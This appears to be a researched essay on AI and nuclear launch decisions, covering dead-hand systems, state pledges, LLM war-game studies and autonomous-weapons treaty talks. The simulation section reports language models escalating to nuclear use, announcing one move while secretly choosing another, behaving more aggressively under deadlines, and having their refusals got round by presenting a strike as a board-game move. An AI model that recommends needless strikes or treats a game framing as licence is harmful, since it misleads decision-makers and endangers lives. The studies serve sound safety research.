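An army could test how well its reviewers catch the machine's errors. Airport security services insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice, which also keeps the screeners alert. A targeting staff could similarly insert false targets in exercises, or in real work if the system removed each one before it could reach a weapon. The army would then know roughly what share of errors its reviewers catch in 20 seconds and in three minutes, and could set the pace of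 review accordingly.

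## Whether a machine should ever decide on nuclear launch

People who disagree about ships' guns and drones mostly agree that a machine should not decide on nuclear launch, for two reasons. First, there is almost no experience on which to test such a machine, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and none has ever faced a real attack by nuclear missiles. A targeting staff can plant false targets and count how many its reviewers catch, but nobody can measure decisions on nuclear launch that way. Second, nobody could undo the machine's mistakes. A missile in flight cannot be called back, and the country it was heading for might fire its own before learning that the launch was an error.

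### How reliable the machine would have to be

Suppose a computer checks once a minute whether a nuclear attack is under way, and raises a false alarm once in every million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it would raise a false alarm about every two years. If the true chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, and the computer never misses one, it would raise about 526 false alarms for every real attack.

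If real attacks came about once in a thousand years, a figure invented for illustration, a machine that launched on its own alarms would be right at least half the time only if it raised no more than one false alarm in a thousand years. Engineers would have to watch it run for about 3,000 years without a false alarm to show this from experience with 95 percent confidence. Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly be wrong when it sounds the alarm.

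Engineers can simulate attacks much faster than that, but a simulation contains only what somebody thought to put into it. The known false alarms had causes the designers had not planned for. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm. Sunlight on clouds caused the alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983.

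A president has no practice at this decision either, and might make it badly. But the officers who dealt with these alarms looked for evidence from outside the system that raised them, and they had time to find it. Engineers could program a machine to wait for such evidence too, but the main American proposal for an automated response was meant to avoid that wait.

### The American proposal for a dead hand

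In August 2019 the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand", a system that could order retaliation by itself. They reasoned that American deterrence depends on the president having time to receive a warning, consult advisers and give an order, and that Russia and China are building fast or stealthy missiles that would leave less time. An enemy that believed it could strike before the president could respond would have less reason to hold back. They concluded that the United States might need an AI-based system, with "predetermined response decisions", that detects an attack, decides and directs the forces.

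People would choose the responses in advance, and the machine would determine whether an attack was happening and which response applied. This is close to Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, with software in the commander's place. Lowther and McGiffin made the proposal again in 2024.

Supporters of automated launch are right that time is short. A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take ten or fifteen minutes. An automatic system could also make a threat more believable, since there would be nobody to talk out of retaliating. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

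The argument is weakest in its claim that retaliation must be fast. To deter an attack, a country has to be able to retaliate, but not within minutes. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, as Holland pointed out when he joked about launching by mail. The attack might still destroy the people and transmitters that send the order. The United States has prepared for this with successors to the president, airborne command posts and, for part of its history, predelegation, all of which put another person in the president's place. A machine would help only if all of these failed, but it would expose the country to the risk of a false alarm every day, even when nobody was planning to attack.

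The military did not take up the idea. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center and wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department, publicly rejected it within weeks. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, wanted AI to help commanders but said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," TechSpot reported.

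### Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin took the name from Perimeter, a Soviet system that people often call the Dead Hand. Blair made it public in 1993. The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which draws on interviews with him. The Soviet Union tested the system in 1984 and put it on duty in early 1985. By their accounts, it worked like this:

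1. In a crisis, the top leadership switched the system on. In normal times it could not order a launch.
2. Sensors looked for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff in Moscow still worked. If they did, it went no further.
4. If bombs had exploded and the links were dead, permission to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
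5. The officers could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

According to Yarynich, people stayed in the system. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a version with nobody in the bunker and rejected it. Other testimony conflicts. In interviews for the Pentagon after the Soviet collapse, a retired general of the rocket forces described sensors that would trigger the command rockets, while a missile designer said the military had rejected that version. Yarynich's account is more detailed, but outsiders have never been able to inspect the equipment.

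Even if he was right, it is hard to know how much judgment the officers would have exercised. They would have been underground and cut off from Moscow, with instruments indicating that the country was under nuclear attack and permission to fire already granted. They might have refused to fire, as Forsyth and his captain were prepared to, or they might have followed the procedure they had trained for. A British submarine captain would be in a similar position, except that the prime minister's letter may forbid retaliation.

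Unlike the American proposal, Perimeter waited for explosions, so a false radar or satellite warning could not have set it off by itself. Yarynich thought this made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, rather than launch at once because he might lose the chance, knowing that somebody would retaliate if the warning turned out to be true. The extra time this gives a person is the best argument for an automated system. A system designed to respond within a missile's short flight time would have to act on the warning itself, and warnings of this kind were false in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

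The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the system was meant to frighten the Americans but fits Yarynich's explanation well. Russia apparently still has it. The commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was on duty. How far Russia has automated it since then is not public.

### What governments have promised

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October, in a paragraph about unintended escalation, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review made much the same promise about the president's decisions, using the phrase "human in the loop." ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the sentence.

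China at first declined to join them. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, said that Beijing had rejected the American position that autonomous systems should not be near any launch decision (The Washington Times, 2024). Five months later, on November 16, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has published an explanation of what changed. The Lima statement is narrower than the Western promise of 2022, which may have made agreement easier.

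*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have said "in some form" that people will remain in control of the decision to launch. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Russia could keep such a promise and still operate Perimeter, as long as the officers in the bunker actually decide whether to launch.

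American law has moved more slowly than American policy. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, but this statement of policy does not prohibit anything. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, but the two it highlights set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a framework for assessing the Pentagon's models.

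The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, with a draft that would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Liang notes that members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI for nuclear *targeting*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier in a separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

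The launch ban was not yet law when the negotiated defense bill came out on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) described separate House and Senate versions. Neither the ban nor the committee's rules for autonomous weapons appears among the headings at the front of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, but defense acts usually cover nuclear forces much later, so the ban may still be in the bill. If the negotiators dropped it, the rule that a person decides would still depend mainly on policy, which a president can change.

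| Commitment | Legal force | What it reserves for people | Does it cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statement, July 2022 | Policy | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Yes, if they are "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| American defense act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in a law | Human action in carrying out the president's decision | Not directly |
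| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | A ban, if enacted | The decision to launch or detonate | No |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | A ban, if enacted | Nuclear targeting | In part, because choosing targets shapes the options |

### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may consult a language model during a crisis, though none of these governments proposes to let one launch missiles. Researchers have tried to find out what a model might recommend.

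Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2024. They tried five language models, one at a time. Each model played all eight invented nations in a simulation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no pattern the researchers could predict. The model that used nuclear weapons most readily was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is a poor guide to how a model bought by an army would act.

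Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models and a more complex game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program randomly replaced some choices with more aggressive ones, to represent accidents or disobeyed orders, and the opponent could not tell that these were unintended.

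At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. Threats seldom worked, and after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

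The most worrying result concerns deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time to the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games. In scenarios with a fixed last turn, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it safe. (The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, and only 12 of the games had a deadline, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.)

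All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but he states explicitly in the main text that it did not. This is reassuring about the model's intentions but much less so about its judgment, because stopping one step short of all-out war leaves almost no margin in a game where accidents happen.

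### One question, asked many times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found a much lower rate of nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises or wars in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts, and put each one to eight models five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

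Part of the difference from Payne's 95 percent comes from the number of choices in his games, which averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, almost half of such games would contain at least one. The rest probably comes from the design, since the goal in Payne's games was to win a long contest against an opponent that kept applying pressure, while Jensen's models gave advice on a single situation with nothing to win.

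Their answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear one in another. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers somewhat and shuffled the order of the options each time. An army could use a setting that varies less, but a model that always gives the same answer may be wrong every time. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

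The answers also depended on which country was asking for advice. Averaged over the models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. But an American officer who asked such a model what North Korea will do could still be misled.

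Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country on the last turn of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike always won, and nobody could retaliate. In one version the country was already winning, so the strike was pointless. GPT-5.2, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek recommended it in every English run, while Claude Opus never did. Claude Sonnet recommended it in 40 percent of English runs and never in Japanese.

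Touchent then added an instruction telling Sonnet to write out all its analysis in a given language. With English, the rate at which Sonnet recommended a needless nuclear attack rose from 40 to 93 percent. With Japanese, and the rest of the prompt still in English, it was 37 percent. Touchent emphasizes the effect of Japanese, and suggests that the language carries more memory of what nuclear weapons do to people. The increase with English seems at least as important, because few people would expect such an instruction to more than double the rate.

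Simulations like these can show that a model is capable of a certain mistake and that its advice depends on things that shouldn't matter, but not how often it would make the mistake in a real crisis. The games reward victory, mention no dead civilians unless a model brings them up, and leave out most of what a government would do, such as calling an ally. Several models refused when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented it as a move in a board game. Their refusals may mean that the games exaggerate the danger, or that anyone can get past the refusal by describing a war as a game. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures don't show whether generals would have been steadier. The results apply only to the versions tested, and companies replace their models every few months.

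These limits are a reason not to treat 95 percent or 2 percent as a forecast. They are an even stronger reason not to let a model decide on launch, because anyone proposing that needs evidence that the model will behave well in untested situations.

### How software can steer a leader who still decides

A promise that a person will decide covers only the last step of a long process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that American nuclear command and control consists of more than 200 separate systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a launch decision as the end of a process that involves many interdependent systems and may have to finish within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk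 Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will first be used in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. AI in either one could influence the president's choice without violating the Biden-Xi statement or the Senate committee's ban.

It could do so in three ways, the first of which is through the warning. The United States has long tried to confirm a satellite's report of a launch with ground radar, because the same error is unlikely to affect both. If a program merges both into one statement that an attack is "97 percent likely", the president can no longer see whether the radar agreed. A flaw in the program would then affect both sources at once.

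Software can also decide which options the president sees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) notes that companies already use AI agents to generate scenarios and recommendations for executives. A list of options can leave out the best one. Jensen and colleagues checked for this flaw in their own arms-control questions, which offered the models a choice between cooperating and not cooperating. When they reran a few of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models took it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, an answer the original choices did not allow. A president with five minutes to choose among three strike plans may not think to ask for a fourth plan, or for the option of waiting.

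The third way is through timing. If a display counts down to the loss of the land-based missiles, the president will see waiting as giving something up. Waiting may mean losing those missiles but not the submarines, and a display that showed both would put much less pressure on the president. Payne's result about deadlines concerns software, but people also take risks they would otherwise avoid when they believe they are about to lose.

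All three could go wrong together. In such a case, a program reads a satellite fault as an attack and reports high confidence. A second program, working from that report, drafts three retaliatory strikes. A clock shows six minutes left to decide. The president picks the smallest strike, and an officer authenticates the order and sends it. This keeps every pledge that requires only that a person make the decision to fire, even though the president had no way to learn that there was no attack.

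The 2022 promises come closer to covering this because they mention "informing" as well as "executing." But someone still has to decide which actions are "critical", and the human in the loop may be only a tired analyst who approves the program's report without checking it. The first of five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, is meaningful human control in nuclear decision-making processes, which is a wider and better target than control of the decision alone.

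Commanders have reasons to want AI in the process, although keeping it out entirely would be safer in some ways. The War Zone's *How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes a US general who wants software to pick the fastest and most secure route for a message "from the decision maker to the shooter." The general says no human operator could work this out with signals going in a hundred directions and some of them compromised. Such software would neither choose war nor write the order, and the crew would still need valid codes, so a ban on machine decisions would not prohibit it. It serves the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, because if it failed, a genuine order might arrive too late or not at all.

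AI might also make false alarms rarer. A program that recognized sunlight on clouds would have helped in 1983, and one that noticed a supposed attack was an exact copy of the previous month's exercise would have helped in 1979. Software could be allowed to cast doubt on a warning, which would give the president more time, but people would still have to confirm any claim that an attack is real, using separate sensors and without seeing the program's conclusion first. The program would sometimes cast doubt on a real attack, and the United States might lose its land-based missiles as a result, though it would still have its submarines.

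## Whether states could agree on a rule and check that it is kept

Nobody inspects the nuclear powers to see whether they keep their promises about human control of launch. For other weapons, governments have been trying since 2013 to write a rule they could all accept. They still disagree about whether it should be binding, and a binding rule would need some way to check compliance. Checking would be harder than counting missiles, because a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting.

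### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts then took over. In 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a "code of conduct" instead, as AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported. In 2023 the members asked the experts to draft "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The talks have not always moved with urgency, and the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical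 Will's *CCW Report*.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) summarises its main points from the UN documents. The report covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, unless the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the particular target and the time. Under the report, governments should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration, area and scale, and make it possible to stop them where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias. The report includes neither of the bans sought by the ICRC, one on weapons that target people and the other on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC complained that the report mostly restated general principles.

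Governments interpreted even this text differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard, and that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

### Who wanted a treaty

Most governments wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though the count depends on the question. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, lists 130 states that have at some time supported a binding instrument. Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, and some of those had not explicitly called for a binding result. At the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, according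 to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

NATO's members are divided. Seventeen of them, including France and Germany, were among the 44 states that backed a paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), which called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The United States, Britain and Türkiye did not back it.

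In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to urge the convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. China had told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it could support a ban, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to do more than people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting that ban.

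Russia argued in Geneva that existing law governs these weapons. The United States proposed a nonbinding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. The United States also said nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary.

### How one sentence became the mandate

The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately demanded a change in the rules of procedure to stop observers such as the European Union from speaking, according to WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026), a report from inside the conference. The talks on autonomous weapons therefore moved into closed informal sessions. At a reception that evening, the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann showed a Peruvian colleague a compromise he had just drafted, then took it to the Americans and the Russians. It would allow negotiations to begin and let governments decide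 later whether the agreement would be legally binding.

The result, which the members adopted in the early hours of 21 November, looks much like that sentence, without the word "negotiations". Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares it with the proposals on the table:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
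| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A document whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is a step forward because the experts will now write the document itself, not just its elements. They must also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, but they too work by consensus, so one government can block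 that recommendation in 2028.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the consensus rule lets a government block a protocol it would have been free to ignore. Opponents have presumably resisted a treaty so hard because they expect it to influence their allies and suppliers, or eventually the law that applies to everyone.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wants frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, days after three states blocked it at a conference that required consensus. A majority also adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Wollenmann defends the Geneva forum as one of the last on the laws of war where the United States, China and Russia still work together.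 That is a good reason to keep talking there, but the other states don't have to wait.

### Whether a rule would bind only the obedient

American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in "those countries that actually comply," as Breaking Defense (2023) put it. One discouraging precedent is the 1930s agreement among the main naval powers that, with few exceptions, a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety. Every large navy already had submarines, so it could abandon the rule simply by giving an order, and the US Navy did so within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule that drones must wait for human approval before firing would be just as easy to drop.

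An army can quickly change a setting to let a drone attack without human approval, but learning to fight that way takes longer. The drone needs software that can recognize targets through smoke and camouflage, and its users need to know where they can send it without killing their own side. The risk of hitting the wrong target kept LOCAAS out of service. An army that had obeyed the rule for ten years would have bought different drones, and its trained officers would never have launched one to attack on its own. It could break the rule immediately, but it would probably use unsupervised drones badly for some months.

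Under a rule requiring human control of the decision to fire, much of the work needed to build an autonomous weapon would still be legal. Software that steers a drone to its target after jamming cuts the link to its operator has to recognize targets such as tanks, and so does software that proposes targets to analysts. An army could develop either one openly and would then have most of what it needs for an autonomous weapon.

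This makes cheating easier, but it also protects the side that obeys. If an enemy's drones began attacking without approval, a country with similar drones could do the same within days or weeks, whereas a country that had given up its nuclear weapons might need years to respond to a violation. The risk to the side that obeys depends on what the treaty forbids. If it restricted only use, members could keep testing autonomous modes and be ready to respond. If it also banned development, they would start far behind, and the American objection would be much stronger.

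Rules can also affect countries that reject them. The United States never joined the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, but in 2016 the American company Textron stopped making the canisters that had scattered skeets over Iraqi armor in 2003. It cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting approval for sales abroad. The treaty was probably only one cause, since Saudi Arabia's use of the weapon in Yemen had provoked an outcry that year. The stigma did not stop the United States from sending Ukraine older cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023.

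A neighbor that stays outside a treaty can weaken the rule even among states that support it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Russia never joined it and has mined large areas of Ukraine. Still, all five had gone without these mines for years, and most members remain in the treaty.

The case for acting early rests on the preemptive ban on blinding lasers, a 1995 protocol that had 111 parties in May 2026. But armies gave up little by accepting it, because a laser that permanently blinds people is not much more useful than a rifle. Armies will want autonomous drones much more, because they can operate despite jamming and a shortage of pilots. It may already be too late for an easy ban on drones that hunt vehicles and launchers. Drones that hunt people are less established, which is a reason to try to ban them first.

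### What inspectors could find

None of the convention's five protocols provides for inspections of a member's armed forces. Even if a new protocol did, examining a drone would reveal little. An inspector could read the software and confirm that it waits for human approval before firing, but a technician could load another version an hour later.

Records of each attack would reveal more. A useful record would show what the software proposed, what the operator saw, who approved the attack and when, and whether the radio link was working. It could show that a claimed approval never happened, or that a reviewer approved a thousand targets at 20-second intervals, a pace that no inspection of the drone would reveal.

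Armies will not hand over such records during a war. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies instead deposit a hash of each record with an international body soon after each attack. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. If a strike later looked suspicious, the army would disclose that one record, and the body would check that it still matched the hash.

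The deposited hashes would also let inspectors pick records at random. If 5 percent of attacks had no genuine approval, a random sample of 60 records would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the share were 1 percent, inspectors would need about 300 records for the same chance. But a matching hash shows only that the record hasn't changed since the hash was deposited. An army could enter a false approval from the start, or leave an attack out. To discover an attack with no record, investigators would need outside evidence, such as a wreck or a video.

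Many states are already legally required to review weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out. A review can identify a weapon that is unpredictable or cannot distinguish its targets before soldiers receive it. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the review covers the design and expected use, not how a unit uses the weapon. Governments could exchange summaries that list the approved targets and the test conditions. A state would then have to explain why a weapon approved for use against vehicles had targeted people.

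Limits on target types are the easiest to check from outside, because a weapon's code can show what it looks for, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. Under a rule against targeting people, such code could establish a violation. A wreck would reveal much less under a rule that a person must approve each attack, because an antenna on it doesn't show that anybody used the radio link to approve anything. (The next army to build such drones will presumably encrypt the code.)

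A rule about targets would also stay relevant longer than one about how sophisticated the software is. The United States warned in its reply to a UN inquiry that technical criteria may become obsolete.

Exercises can show what an army expects to do. European and North American states agreed decades ago to notify one another of large exercises and invite observers. At a drone exercise, observers could time how long officers took to approve each attack. They could also ask the hosts to cut a drone's link in mid-flight, to see whether it flew home, crashed or began searching for something to attack. The hosts could install software that complied with the rule just for the exercise. But if they planned to fight differently, they would have to train crews for that elsewhere, and thousands of soldiers would know about it, some of whom might talk or be captured.

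These methods would probably miss one unit that changed a setting for one night. They are more likely to catch an army that does so routinely, because routine use leaves wrecks, training manuals and witnesses. But exposure might take months, and by then the advantage could already have decided the war.

### What a policy, a lock and a treaty can each prevent

A government could require human approval in a written policy, build a physical lock into the weapon, or promise it in a treaty. The three restrain different people:

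| Restraint | Who can lawfully remove it | How quickly | Who could defy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy, such as the Pentagon's directive | The defense secretary, the deputy or the president | A day, by memo | A commander, at the risk of punishment |
| Physical lock, such as the safe on American missile submarines | Higher command, by giving crews the combination | As fast as a message can reach them | A crew with enough tools and time |
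| Protocol to the convention | The government, by giving notice | A year, or longer in wartime | The government, at once |

A policy is the easiest to change. President Obama restricted American use of landmines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. None of them needed a vote in Congress. Still, a policy determines what the services buy and test while it lasts, and a drone built without a data link will still lack one if the next president wants it.

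A lock restrains the people who hold the weapon much better than it restrains their superiors. Commanders could defeat the Navy's safe by telling every crew the combination. According to Blair, the Air Force did much the same with the early Minuteman locks.

An army could fit a drone with a similar lock, so that its warhead armed only after receiving a coded signal from an operator. Without that signal, a software fault could not cause the drone to kill anyone. But the drone would also be useless whenever jamming blocked the signal, which is the always/never dilemma again. Removing the lock might take a depot weeks on a large missile, but a soldier with a soldering iron could probably do it in minutes on a $400 drone. An army losing drones to jamming would be tempted to order its soldiers to remove the locks.

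A treaty takes the longest to leave lawfully. Under Article 9 of the convention, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, and if the country is in an armed conflict covered by the convention at that point, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A government can still break the rule, as the navies broke theirs, but it must then justify that to allies who have kept it and to companies whose own governments may forbid them to help.

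The treaty could require the other two restraints by obliging its members to put a rule on human approval into their military orders and to build arming locks into large weapons that have time to wait for a signal. A defense secretary would then have to persuade the government to leave the treaty or violate it before cancelling the policy by memo. A ship's missile defenses would need an exception. Cheap drones might need one too, because a lock that soldiers can remove in minutes would add little to a written order.
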